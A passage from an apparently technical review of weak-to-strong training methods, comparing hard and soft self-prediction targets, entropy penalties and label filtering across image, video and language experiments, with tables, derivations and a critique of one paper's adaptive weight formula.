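| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 10,000 | 63.9 | 59.2 | 62.2 |

Soft labels did better on all three datasets, although the difference on SVHN was negligible. On CIFAR-100, where the teacher was wrong about a third of the time, both students did worse than their teacher, but the one trained on soft labels fell less far behind.

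These results don't carry over directly to weak-to-strong training. The teachers were trained on true labels, and their predictions were the only labels on the extra images, so there were no weak supervisor's labels to conflict with them. But the results fit the earlier calculation that saving a soft prediction keeps it from cancelling out. Xie and colleagues also found, in preliminary tests on ImageNet, that using the current predictions of the model being trained worked less well than using those of a finished teacher. They attributed this to the model's inaccurate and uncertain predictions early in training, a problem that warming up the blend weight is also meant to reduce.

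### Weak-to-strong image classifiers

*Vision Superalignment* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the confidence loss to image models. Its hard target is the student's most likely class, without the class balancing that Burns and colleagues used. The study compared a version of the loss with a fixed blend weight, one with a weight that varies by example, and ordinary distillation, which doesn't use the student's own predictions as a target.

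In most of their experiments, the student also had true labels. Their claim that weak supervision can beat training a strong model on the full dataset rests on those experiments. The next table shows only the experiments in which students learned from weak labels alone. Its last column shows the same student's accuracy when trained on true labels. All figures are percentages.

| Supervisor and student | Supervisor | No own target | Hard, fixed weight | Hard, adaptive weight | True labels |
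| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100: ShuffleNet-V1, ResNet32×4 | 72.40 | 77.92 | 78.25 | 78.48 | 79.90 |
| CIFAR-100: ShuffleNet-V1, WRN-40-2 | 72.40 | 76.45 | 76.37 | 76.66 | 77.20 |
| CIFAR-100: MobileNetV2, VGG13 | 66.85 | 72.13 | 72.51 | 72.93 | 75.26 |
| CIFAR-100: MobileNetV2, ResNet50 | 66.85 | 73.32 | 74.48 | 74.67 | 80.43 |
| CIFAR-100: ShuffleNet-V2, ResNet32×4 | 74.44 | 78.27 | 78.81 | 79.04 | 79.90 |
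| ImageNet: ResNet50, ViT-B | 80.36 | 82.32 | 82.38 | 82.51 | 83.53 |
| iNaturalist (species): ViT-B student | 67.42 | 71.57 | 71.73 | 71.99 | 75.28 |

The fixed hard target beat ordinary distillation in six of the seven settings, but by more than half a point in only two. The largest gain came with MobileNetV2 and ResNet50, where the fixed weight raised PGR from 0.48 to 0.56 and the adaptive weight raised it to 0.58. On ImageNet, PGR was 0.62 without an own target, 0.64 with the fixed weight and 0.68 with the adaptive one. The fixed weight's gain on ImageNet came from classifying 30 more of the 50,000 test images correctly.

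The adaptive weight did best in all seven settings, beating the fixed weight by 0.13 to 0.42 points. That consistency is some evidence in its favor, but several settings share a supervisor or student, and the CIFAR-100 results average only three runs with no spread reported. Guo and colleagues also found that the fixed version's results depended heavily on its blend weight, so part of the adaptive version's lead may reflect how hard that weight is to tune.

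These experiments did not test a soft own target, so they can't show whether hard targets are better. They show that adding a hard own target usually helped a little. The CIFAR-100 students also seem to have had no pretraining, unlike the strong students in language experiments, so whatever made their predictions better than the supervisor's had to come from their design and the weak labels.

The fixed hard target did less well in further experiments, where Guo and colleagues corrupted some of the dataset's own labels. They used "symmetric" errors, which replace a label with a random class, and "asymmetric" errors, which replace it with a particular, usually similar class. The students learned both from these corrupted labels and from a slightly smaller supervisor.

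| Data and errors | No supervisor | Ordinary distillation | Hard, fixed weight | Hard, adaptive weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric | 93.69 | 93.54 | 92.60 | 93.69 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 96.13 | 95.90 | 95.10 | 96.13 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% asymmetric | 74.80 | 75.49 | 74.99 | 75.61 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% symmetric | 78.20 | 77.61 | 78.34 | 78.64 |

With the fixed weight, the hard target was less accurate than ordinary distillation in three of the four cases, by 0.9 and 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.5 points on CIFAR-100 with asymmetric errors. On CIFAR-10 it was also less accurate than the supervisor. The adaptive weight avoided these drops in accuracy, but on CIFAR-10 it gave no benefit over training without a supervisor. The two accuracies match to the second decimal in both CIFAR-10 rows, which is odd for separately trained networks.

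### A weight that falls when the student is sure

The adaptive weight is supposed to let the student rely on its own prediction when it is confident. The formula that Guo and colleagues printed has the opposite effect when the two models disagree. Write c for the probability the student gives its own likeliest class, and d for the probability it gives the weak supervisor's likeliest class. The printed weight is

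α = e^(−ln c) / (e^(−ln c) + e^(−ln d))

where −ln c is the student's cross-entropy with its own hard prediction, and −ln d is its cross-entropy with the supervisor's. Since e^(−ln c) is just 1/c, this simplifies to

α = (1/c) / (1/c + 1/d) = d / (c + d)

c is the student's highest class probability, so d can't exceed c and α can't exceed ½. α equals ½ when both models predict the same class, in which case the student's own target can't change the answer. When they predict different classes, α shrinks as the student becomes more confident.

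Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student favours "yes". The table compares the printed weight with a reversed weight, c / (c + d), which would match the stated purpose.

| Student's prediction | Printed weight | Resulting target | Reversed weight | Resulting target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.6 | 0.72 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.7 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.9 | 0.93 |

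With the printed weight, a student at 0.9 gets a target of 0.37, which is closer to "no", so its prediction falls almost as fast as it would with the weak label alone. But its answer doesn't change, because the weight rises as its confidence falls. If the student can fit this example separately and training treats the weight as a fixed number, the prediction settles at 0.59, compared with 0.65 for a fixed weight of ½. At 0.59, the prediction is close enough to 0.5 that updates from other examples could easily change the answer to "no".

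The reversed weight would be riskier. Its target is always above the student's prediction in this example, so any student that leaned toward "yes", even at 0.51, would drift to complete certainty, even if "yes" was wrong. The printed weight may have worked well because it leaves a confident student open to correction and never lets the student's own target count for more than half. This would also fit its better results with corrupted labels. The explanation holds only if the experiments used the formula as printed, and the program may have differed.

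Guo and colleagues also divide the logits by a temperature when they compute the weight, and tried temperatures from 0.1 to 8. For the student with 0.9 confidence, a temperature of 8 raises the weight from 0.10 to 0.43, which makes the loss nearly the same as a hard target with a fixed weight of ½. At a temperature of 0.1, the weight is practically zero, so the student's own target has no effect when the student and supervisor clearly disagree. They observed that the weight was exactly ½ for more and more images as training went on. Either version of the formula would produce this if the student came to agree with its supervisor more often, so it doesn't show that the weight favoured the student where the student was right.

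This is also the image-model loss that did worse than weak labels alone in most of the language tests in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*.

### An entropy penalty for judging video quality

The best evidence for a soft own target in weak-to-strong training comes from video. *Generalizable Video Quality Assessment via Weak-to-Strong Learning* (Cao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trained large models that accept video and text to judge which of two videos looks better. The labels came from five existing quality models and from videos artificially damaged by known amounts. The student chose one of five verdicts, from "superior" to "inferior".

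Cao and colleagues added what they call a confidence loss, citing Burns and colleagues and Guo and colleagues. The loss is the average entropy of the student's predictions, so it is an entropy penalty with no hard target.

They measured how closely each student's ranking of videos matched human ratings, using rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match. The table gives the results for two students with and without the penalty. Familiar videos resemble those the existing quality models were trained on. Unfamiliar ones include videos of computer games, videos with unusual frame rates and heavily compressed footage.

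| Student | Familiar, without | Familiar, with | Unfamiliar, without | Unfamiliar, with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.852 | 0.853 | 0.641 | 0.663 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.849 | 0.849 | 0.628 | 0.648 |

The penalty made no real difference on familiar videos but improved both students by about 0.02 on unfamiliar ones. Qwen improved most on videos with unusual frame rates (0.472 to 0.511) and on compressed high-resolution videos (0.492 to 0.524). The similar result for both students makes chance a less likely explanation. But the experiment did not include a hard target, which might have helped more.

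It is also doubtful that the penalty worked by protecting the student's disagreements, as Cao and colleagues suggest. Its weight adapts during training, and after the warm-up it is

λ = e^(H/0.1) / (e^(H/0.1) + e^(CE/0.1))

where H is the entropy of the student's prediction and CE is its cross-entropy with the weak label. To see the effect, take a single choice between two verdicts and a hard weak label. If the student gives the label's verdict a probability of 0.9, then H is 0.33, CE is 0.11 and λ is 0.90. If it gives that verdict only 0.1, CE rises to 2.30 and λ falls to almost zero. (Averaging over the other words in the student's answer makes the contrast less extreme but doesn't reverse it.)

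The penalty therefore acts mainly where the student already agrees with its label. When the student confidently disagrees, it learns almost entirely from the label, much as it does with the weight printed in *Vision Superalignment*. The gain on unfamiliar videos may have come from making the student more certain of the answers it shared with the labels, or from training it less on labels it had already learned.

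The same study found a larger benefit from the student's saved predictions. After the first round of training, Cao and colleagues used the student's scores to relabel pairs of videos, then trained further on the pairs where the student and its supervisors differed most. The correlation on unfamiliar videos was 0.722 with the new labels, compared with 0.657 when they selected difficult pairs but kept the old labels. The new labels were hard, so this result supports saved predictions as hard targets, but the comparison did not include soft ones.

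### Contributions outside the target

Two later image studies improved on the confidence losses without using the student's own predictions as a target. In *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification*, Li, Erfani and colleagues (2025) used CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with text, as the strong student. They froze its image network and trained only one vector per class, which started as CLIP's representation of a phrase such as "a photo of a dog". The student assigned each image to the class with the most similar vector.

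The loss was ordinary distillation from the weak supervisor. The student's knowledge entered through the starting vectors and the frozen network, which training on weak labels could not overwrite. On DomainNet, a dataset with 345 classes in six visual styles, the method scored 3.67% better than strong baselines, which included the hard target with both fixed and adaptive weights. Because the method also changes which parts of the model can learn, the result is weak evidence about the loss by itself. It suggests that limiting what weak labels can change is an alternative to correcting them with the student's predictions.

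In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) studied supervisors that label unfamiliar kinds of images. A student trained simply on the weak labels did worse than its supervisor on 11 of 19 types of corrupted photograph. To address this, they trained several supervisors. The student first trained on images where all the supervisors agreed, then learned how much weight to give each one.

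Here the student's predictions influence the target without being part of it, because training shifts weight toward the supervisors whose labels fit those predictions best. Self-confirmation is still a danger, since an untrained student would favour whichever supervisor happened to resemble it. Jeon and colleagues introduced the warm-up for that reason. On image tasks with unfamiliar data, their method improved on the best alternative by 55%. The alternatives included the fixed and adaptive hard targets, but no soft own target.

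## How do the amount and kind of label error change the choice?

When a student learns from many examples, random label errors largely cancel out, and hard and soft targets work about equally well. But if the student learns the pattern in a weak supervisor's errors, it repeats those errors in its own predictions, and neither hard nor soft targets built from those predictions can remove them.

### How much does softness add when errors are random?

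Takanami and colleagues analysed a model that retrains only on its own saved predictions, which corresponds to a blend weight of 1. Their examples form two overlapping clusters, one per class, and a fixed share of the labels, chosen at random, is wrong. A linear classifier learns from these labels, and a second copy then learns from the first one's predictions. They calculated the test error with a method from statistical physics that is very accurate in simulations but is not a rigorous proof. They searched for the sharpness k and the penalty on large model weights that gave the lowest error, then searched again using only hard targets.

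Since a very large k gives a hard target, the best result of the first search can't be worse than the best hard target, and the difference between them measures how much softness can add. Softness added almost nothing when many labels were wrong and data was plentiful. With few wrong labels or little data, the soft target helped noticeably more than the hard one, but both gains were small. When every label was correct, a version of the model trained with squared error improved by less than 0.4% at every dataset size tested. So the extra information in soft probabilities helps very little in a linear yes-or-no classifier.

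A simplified case shows why the amount of data matters. With a very strong penalty, the classifier just adds up the training examples, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1. Let f be the share of wrong labels, r the number of training examples per feature and v the variance within each cluster, with the cluster centres at +1 and −1. The first model's score for a training example whose true answer is "yes" is then

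score = (1 − 2f) ± v/r + random noise

The first term is what the model has learned from all the examples. The second is the influence of the example's own label, which is positive if the label is right and negative if it is wrong. With 40% of labels wrong and v = 0.5, the first term is 0.2. The second has a magnitude of 5 with 0.1 examples per feature and 0.05 with 10.

The table gives the test error in percent for this case. The figures for rounded scores come from an extension of Takanami and colleagues' calculation, and the others follow from their formula.

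| Examples per feature | Noisy labels | Retrained on scores | Retrained on rounded scores | True labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 45.0 | 44.4 | 45.0 | 28.2 |
| 1 | 35.0 | 27.0 | 28.8 | 12.4 |
| 10 | 17.3 | 10.1 | 9.7 | 8.4 |
| 100 | 9.1 | 8.1 | 8.0 | 7.9 |

With 0.1 examples per feature, each example's own label dominates its score, and rounding the scores reproduces 99.9% of the original labels, much as in the case Das and Sanghavi studied. The unrounded scores still retain a little of what the model learned from the other examples. With 10 examples per feature, the rounded predictions are right on 83% of the training data, compared with 60% for the original labels, and rounding helps slightly. Retraining brings the largest gains at intermediate data sizes, because with 100 examples per feature the first model has already averaged out most of the noise.

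Takanami and colleagues tested these predictions on CIFAR-10 photographs of cats and dogs, with 40% of the training labels flipped. They trained only a final layer on top of a frozen image network. With the smaller of two networks, one round of retraining improved performance by about 5% when there was a moderate amount of data, and by almost nothing when there was a lot. Hard targets alone removed much of the noise, and soft targets added more benefit when there was less data. The larger network performed better before retraining and improved less.

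The penalty and the sharpness were chosen using the test error, so these gains are a best case. Choosing them this way also favours the soft target, which has one more setting to tune. On the published sample images, the best targets were consistently more extreme than the probabilities of a model tuned for its own accuracy. This somewhat supports moderate sharpening over leaving the probabilities unchanged.

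Repeating the process helps only for a few rounds. With balanced classes, 40% of labels wrong and at least 10 examples per feature, three well-tuned rounds brought the error close to that of a model trained on true labels. But under a very strong penalty, repeating the process indefinitely leaves the model guessing if there are fewer than v² examples per feature, where v is the variance of the clusters (fewer than four examples when v is 2). When one class is more common, repeated rounds can also push the model toward giving almost every example the same answer. Takanami and colleagues prevented this by keeping the model's overall lean toward "yes" or "no" fixed after the first round, which has much the same purpose as class balancing in the confidence loss.

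### When are rounded predictions better than the labels?

Das, Dhillon and colleagues (2025) proved in *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* that retraining on hard predictions can improve a model. They used the same kind of classifier, which adds up the labelled examples, but on two classes that a flat boundary separates perfectly. Each label is wrong with probability f, independently of everything else. If a mislabelled example lies far from the boundary, the correct labels on most of the examples around it outweigh its wrong label, and the model predicts the right answer. The predictions can therefore be more accurate than the labels, and most of their errors are near the boundary.

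The proof compares the smallest error the first model could have with the largest error the retrained model could have. Both bounds fall exponentially as the data grow, at a rate that depends on (1 − 2f)² for the first model and approximately 1 − 2f for the retrained one, where f is the fraction of wrong labels. These factors are 0.16 and 0.4 when 30% of labels are wrong, and 0.01 and 0.1 at 45%, so the advantage of retraining grows as f approaches ½. The other constants in the two bounds differ, so the proof guarantees a lower error after retraining only if f is close enough to ½.

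It also requires a suitable number of training examples, n. If d is the number of features, the condition is, up to constant factors and the distance between the classes,

D · ln D ≲ n ≲ d · D, where D = d / (1 − 2f)²

For 100 features, D is 2,500 when 40% of labels are wrong and 10,000 when 45% are. The lower limit exists because retraining can't be expected to help until the first model is more accurate than its labels, and no method can reliably reach high accuracy with far fewer than D examples. The upper limit may only result from the way the proof was done.

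Well-separated classes need less data. D is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the gap between each class and the boundary, so doubling the gap divides D by 16. In a simulation with 50 features, 300 examples and 40% of labels wrong, retraining raised test accuracy from 89% to 97.7%. When the gap was about a quarter narrower, retraining left accuracy at 68%.

This result covers only hard predictions, without comparing them with soft ones, and only the case where every label is equally likely to be wrong.

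### Keeping only the examples where label and prediction agree

Das and colleagues got larger gains from consensus retraining, which drops the examples where prediction and label differ. They tested it on labels that a privacy method had randomised. The table's values are percentages, and its last three columns show test accuracy.

| Dataset | Labels correct | First model | Retrained on all predictions | Retrained where both agree |
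| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 32.6 | 57.8 | 60.1 | 63.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.7 | 85.2 | 86.7 | 87.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.4 | 23.5 | 24.4 | 30.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.1 | 55.8 | 57.0 | 59.5 |
| AG News (four topics) | 35.5 | 69.2 | 75.6 | 81.0 |

On the noisiest version of CIFAR-100, the model's predictions matched the labels on only 11% of the examples, but 76% of those labels were right, compared with 22% of all the labels and 25% of all the predictions. Agreement was a better filter than confidence. When Das and colleagues kept the half of the examples on which the model was most confident, accuracy reached only 25.0% on the same data.

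This method keeps an example only if the student's prediction agrees with its label. It doesn't change the labels, so there is no blend weight to choose. But agreement is good evidence that a label is right only if the student and supervisor make separate mistakes. Take a yes-or-no task where 70% of the labels and 80% of the predictions are right. If the errors are independent, the two agree on 62% of examples, and 90% of those labels are right. If the student errs only where the supervisor does, they agree on 90% of examples, but only 78% of those labels are right. If the student has copied all the supervisor's errors, they always agree, and the filter removes nothing.

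Das and colleagues also tried labels from human annotators, whose errors are presumably less random. On a human-labelled version of CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 55.5% to 56.9% with all predictions and to 57.7% with only those that agreed with the given labels. The 2.2-point gain with agreeing predictions is smaller than the 3.7 points for randomised labels that gave a first model of about the same accuracy. But the two experiments used different learning rates, so the smaller gain may not be due to the kind of error.

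There is less evidence on random errors in weak-to-strong training itself. In their f-divergence experiments, Yao and colleagues inverted between 10% and 50% of the soft weak labels, so that a label of 0.8 became 0.2. Without a target from the student's own predictions, accuracy under ordinary cross-entropy fell markedly, while the squared Hellinger distance was the most robust loss with up to 40% of labels inverted. Its advantage was smaller when they added the student's hard target, which they took to mean that this target already limits the harm from noise. But they seem to have tested the hard target only on weak labels without added errors. In the corrupted-label tests in *Vision Superalignment*, a fixed hard target mostly did worse than none, which is a reason for caution about their interpretation.

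### Errors that a student can imitate

Burns and colleagues tested whether the kind of error matters when the number of errors stays the same. They began with linear classifiers that answered science questions using features from a mid-sized model in the GPT-4 family. The supervisor could use only some of the features and the student could use all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly. The student was barely more accurate than the supervisor, and it agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right.

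They then replaced the supervisor's labels with true labels, flipping some at random to match the supervisor's accuracy. This time the student did much better than its labels. In a third version, they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that the student could imitate. The student recovered roughly that supervisor's original accuracy, so training had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones. None of these students was trained on its own predictions, but the results show what kind of predictions such training would have used.

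In a second experiment, Burns and colleagues used ordinary language tasks and six sets of labels with the same error rate. The errors fell on

- the examples that the weak model actually got wrong
- random examples
- the longest questions
- the shortest questions
- the examples on which the strong model trained on true labels was least confident
- the examples which that strong model got right most confidently

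Students' results varied widely between the six kinds of label error, with and without methods for improving them. With the weak model's own errors, students often improved at first and then began to learn the errors. They learned the errors much faster when these fell on the longest questions, since a rule based on length is easy to learn. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training.

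In the third experiment, Burns and colleagues added a sentence to every question stating whether the weak model had labeled the answer correct, so the student could match the weak labels by reading that sentence, without using any knowledge of the task. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 ± 0.003 for training on weak labels alone, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 ± 0.108 for the confidence loss. The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but its average gain was small compared with the spread.

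Using the student's own predictions as targets helped so little because the student learns mainly from the weak labels during the warm-up, and here the quickest way to fit them is to copy the sentence. A hard target or an entropy penalty then makes the student more confident in the errors it has copied. Suppose the right answer is "yes", the weak label is 0.3 and the student has learned to predict 0.3. A soft target with a stop-gradient leaves the prediction at 0.3. A hard target with α = ½ rounds the prediction to 0, which lowers the combined target to 0.15, and an entropy penalty also pushes the prediction toward "no".

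Burns and colleagues found that a standard remedy for noisy labels, a version of cross-entropy designed to tolerate noise, did not help with ordinary weak labels either. They also added random noise to the weak labels. This made the labels harder to imitate, especially early in training, but the students ended up no better.

### What carries over from random to systematic errors?

We again use the group of examples whose right answer is "yes". The supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 on 70% of them and 0.1 on the other 30%. The student starts at 0.9 on all of them, the blend weight is ½ and the threshold is 0.5. The table gives the student's final prediction for the 30% the supervisor got wrong.

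| Can the student recognise the errors? | Weak labels alone | Entropy penalty | Hard target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Yes | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.55 |

With random errors, the student answers "yes" in every case, and the choice between hard and soft targets affects only its confidence. With recognisable errors, the student keeps the right answer only with the hard target. The choice therefore matters more for weak supervisors than the theory of random errors suggests. However, the hard target can preserve a right answer only if the student still gives that answer when the blend weight rises.

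More data averages out random errors, which is why the guarantee of Das and colleagues requires a minimum number of examples. If the errors have a pattern, more data gives the student more opportunity to learn it. The finding that retraining helps most when many labels are wrong applies to random errors, because a higher rate of them leaves more for the student to correct. It doesn't carry over to errors with a pattern the student can learn, because a higher rate of those also makes the student's predictions worse.

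For both kinds of error, the student's prediction must be right more often than the weak label when the two differ. A developer can't check this from the error rate alone, since 30% of labels being wrong can be nearly harmless or can set the limit on what the student learns. A more informative check, which requires no true labels, is whether the student's agreement with the supervisor keeps rising on examples it has not trained on. The warning sign is agreement above the supervisor's estimated accuracy.

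### Does filtering the weak labels first make an own target unnecessary?

A filter that detects wrong weak labels could remove systematic errors before the student learns them. *Trust Functions* trains a small network to do this. The network uses the weak model's internal activations at the end of its answer to estimate the probability that the answer is right. It learns from questions with true labels, taken from another dataset if necessary. The student then trains only on the weak labels with the highest estimates.

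The next table compares filtered weak labels with the same number of unfiltered weak labels and the same number of true labels. All figures are percentages, and the last three columns give the student's accuracy. The supervisors had between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters.

| Student and task | Kept labels correct | Unfiltered | Filtered | True labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 2 13B, multiple choice | 93 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
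| Qwen3-14B, multiple choice | 98 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, competition mathematics | 69 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| OLMo 2 13B, chess puzzles | 93 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, chess puzzles | 95 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

On multiple-choice questions, filtering the labels closed nearly the whole gap with training on true labels, so targets based on the student's own predictions had almost nothing left to add. The same was true in chess with Qwen3-14B, where the filtered student did better than the one trained on true labels. Replacing the remaining 5% of "wrong" moves with the official solutions lowered accuracy slightly, from 44.1% to 43.6%. Many of those moves were good alternatives, so a target that corrected them would have lowered accuracy too.

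Agreement between two weak models was a much worse filter. With it, OLMo 2 13B reached 76.7% on the multiple-choice questions and Qwen3-14B reached 85.1%, lower than with no filter. This fits the idea that agreement helps less when both sources make the same mistakes. A filter trained on true labels can learn to recognise such mistakes.

That advantage depends on having true labels for similar tasks. When shown one right and one wrong chess move, the filter picked the right one 84% of the time after training on 1,000 labelled examples, and 96% of the time after 50,000. A filter trained on chess and applied to multiple-choice questions was right only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The confidence loss requires no true labels, so it can still be used where no suitable labelled data exist.

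Filtering also discards examples, and the ones it keeps tend to be easy. In chess, the filter for the smallest Qwen model favoured puzzles with lower difficulty ratings. This may be part of the reason OLMo 2 13B scored 13 points lower on chess than it did when trained on true labels, although 93% of its filtered labels were correct. Training the student on its own predictions for the kept examples would do little about this, but its predictions could serve as labels for the discarded ones. The choice between hard and soft targets would then be the same as in semi-supervised learning, where soft labels were safer when the labelling model was unsure.

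*Trust Functions* presents filtering as compatible with changes to the training method, but it does not test filtering against or alongside the confidence loss, or any other loss that uses the student's own predictions as targets. Combining the two has the most room to help in mathematics, where 31% of the labels kept after filtering were still wrong.

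## How does the capability gap change the choice?

The case for a hard target is strongest when the student is far more capable than its supervisor. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, the confidence loss made small students slightly worse and large ones much better. Nobody seems to have varied the gap in the same way for a soft, sharpened or product target, so the evidence shows when a hard target is better than no such target, but not when it is better than a soft one.

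### The scaling result

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family. The largest had about ten million times the pretraining compute of the smallest. They paired supervisors and students of many sizes, trained the students on 22 yes-or-no language tasks with and without the confidence loss, and took the median PGR across the tasks.

Students trained only on weak labels recovered more than 20% of the performance gap, even when the supervisor was very weak and the student had many orders of magnitude more compute. The share of the gap recovered (PGR) rose with the size of either model and was often above 50% for the largest students.

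Adding the hard target slightly lowered the results for smaller students, but for the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. GPT-4 trained this way on labels from a GPT-2-level model came close to GPT-3.5's performance.

The results behind these medians vary widely between tasks. On many datasets, the student recovered nearly the whole gap, even with the smallest supervisors. On others, the loss helped little or did harm, for example where the gap was small or where larger models did worse even when trained on true labels. A bigger student is a less reliable source of targets on datasets of the latter kind.

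### Larger students copy fewer mistakes

Student-supervisor agreement is the share of test questions that both models answer in the same way. On a yes-or-no task, it reveals how many of the supervisor's mistakes the student repeats. If the supervisor's accuracy is S, the student's is T and they agree on a share A of the questions, then

share of mistakes repeated = (A + 1 − S − T) / (2(1 − S))

Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student is right 72% of the time, and they agree on 76% of questions. The student then repeats 55% of the supervisor's mistakes. If the student's accuracy were 84% and agreement were 68%, it would repeat 30% of them. The student repeats less than half of the supervisor's mistakes exactly when agreement is lower than the student's accuracy. Burns and colleagues saw agreement below student accuracy in the few settings where the confidence loss worked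 best.

Even when the training loss included no target based on the student's own predictions, larger students agreed with their supervisors less than smaller ones did, especially on questions the supervisor got wrong. This was surprising because a larger model has more capacity to fit the labels. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller models when fine-tuning data is limited. The confidence loss lowered agreement further. A large student therefore probably finishes the warm-up with fewer copied mistakes, so the answers that the hard target reinforces are more often correct.

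When the capability gap was small, a student trained on weak labels alone typically kept improving until the end of training, but when the gap was large, its accuracy often rose and then fell as it learned the supervisor's errors.

Across their language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that stopping at the best step, as judged by true labels, gave a PGR 10 points higher than stopping when accuracy on held-out weak labels peaked. For large gaps, recall that this advantage was about 15 points in plain training but only about 5 with the confidence loss. (Picking the best step slightly overstates accuracy, because the measurements are noisy.)

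This suggests that the hard target reduces overfitting to weak labels, but that can explain only part of its benefit. The difference between 15 and 5 is 10 points, while the gain for the most unequal pair was about 55. The comparison is rough because the figures cover different groups of models. Still, stopping plain training at its best step would have raised that pair's result to perhaps 40%, half of what the confidence loss achieved, so the loss must also have produced better students at their best step.

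Theoretical work supports the view that timing matters. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that, with abundant data, there is an early stopping point at which the student fits every correctly labelled training example while its training loss is still large. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists early stopping among the existing explanations for why students outperform their supervisors, along with greater capacity and different regularisation. In one regime it analyses, the student improves on its supervisor only above a certain width, and above that width more weak labels help instead of hurting.

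### When is the student's answer better than the label?

Take a hard target with a blend weight of ½, a threshold of 0.5 and soft weak labels. The blended target always favours the student's current answer, so the hard target in effect replaces the supervisor's answers with the student's. Where the two models agree, the answer stays the same. Where they disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right. If they disagree on a share D of examples, and the student is right on a share q of those, the accuracy of the targets changes by

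qD − (1 − q)D = D(2q − 1)

Replacing the supervisor's labels with the student's hard predictions changes label accuracy by the student's accuracy minus the supervisor's. The hard target therefore improves the labels only if the student is more accurate than the supervisor, which means it is right on more than half of the examples where they disagree. The gain can't exceed the rate of disagreement, so a student that disagrees with its supervisor on 10% of examples can be at most 10 percentage points more accurate.

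The next table shows this for a small and a large gap, assuming the two models make independent errors. In the rows with early errors, the student gets another 5% of examples wrong because it is still learning the task.

| Gap | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Disagreements | Student right when they disagree | Change in target accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 78% | 80% | 33% | 53% | +2 points |
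| Small, early errors | 78% | 75% | 36% | 46% | −3 points |
| Large | 60% | 85% | 43% | 79% | +25 points |
| Large, early errors | 60% | 80% | 44% | 73% | +20 points |

If the student is still making early errors when the warm-up ends, the hard target tends to preserve them. When the capability gap is small, the benefit is also small, and these errors outweigh it. When the gap is large, the same errors remove only a fifth of the benefit. This would explain why small students did slightly worse with the confidence loss.

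Copying has a milder effect. If the student adopted the supervisor's answer on a random half of the examples, the two gains without early errors would shrink to 1 point and 12.5 points. Copying does more damage if the student copies the supervisor's mistakes more readily than its correct answers.

Yao and colleagues prove a related result for reverse KL. With errors measured as KL divergence from the true answers,

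student's error ≤ supervisor's error − KL(student‖supervisor)

Under this bound, all disagreement is improvement. The proof assumes, among other things, that one possible student is exactly right. A second theorem drops this assumption but adds a term that shrinks as the best possible student improves, and others that shrink with more data. Disagreement is therefore better evidence of improvement when the student is highly capable.

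### A small gap may favour a softer target

A hard target treats hesitant and confident answers alike. Suppose that, after the early errors in the table, half of the student's answers are confident and 95% of those are right. To match the student's overall accuracy, its hesitant answers must be right 55% of the time in the small-gap case and 65% in the large-gap case. A softer method might keep the student's answer only when it is confident and otherwise follow the supervisor. If the supervisor is equally accurate on both halves, the targets have these accuracies:

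| Gap | Weak labels | Hard target | Student's answer only when confident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 78% | 75% | 86.5% |
| Large | 60% | 80% | 77.5% |

The softer rule does better when the gap is small, because the supervisor is more reliable than the student's low-confidence answers, but the hard target does better when the gap is large enough that even those answers are right more often than the supervisor's. An entropy penalty with a high blend weight behaves roughly like the softer rule, since the student keeps disagreeing with the supervisor only if it starts out confident enough.

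The calculation is idealised. Questions the student is unsure about are probably harder for the supervisor too, which would reduce the softer rule's advantage. The calculation also requires a student whose confidence tracks its accuracy early in training. EleutherAI found no convincing gain from an entropy penalty when the capability gap was fairly small, so the prediction still lacks direct support.

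### What the scaling curves leave mixed together

The largest students also had a higher maximum blend weight, 0.75 instead of 0.5, so part of their improvement could come from the weight rather than the gap. Training every student at both weights would separate the two effects.

The capability gap is also hard to separate from student size, because the largest gaps always involve the largest students. On seven of the tasks, Burns and colleagues tested how well models answered from a prompt with either no examples or five correctly labelled ones. Models of most sizes did poorly, but accuracy rose sharply for the largest, which on many tasks did about as well with five examples as after fine-tuning. The benefit of the hard target may depend more on whether the student can already do the task from a prompt than on how far its supervisor is behind it.

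Pretraining had probably exposed the largest models, at least indirectly, to many of these tasks, such as the simple science questions in SciQ. The models' own answers may be less reliable on questions that require knowledge nobody has written down. Future models may also imitate their supervisors better, and the confidence loss recovered very little of the gap when a sentence in the prompt made imitation trivial.

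The most important missing evidence for choosing a form is a scaling curve for any alternative to the hard target. The product target's advantage over plain training could also grow with the capability gap, so we can't tell whether the hard target's lead widens, narrows or reverses.

### Does the pattern hold in open models?

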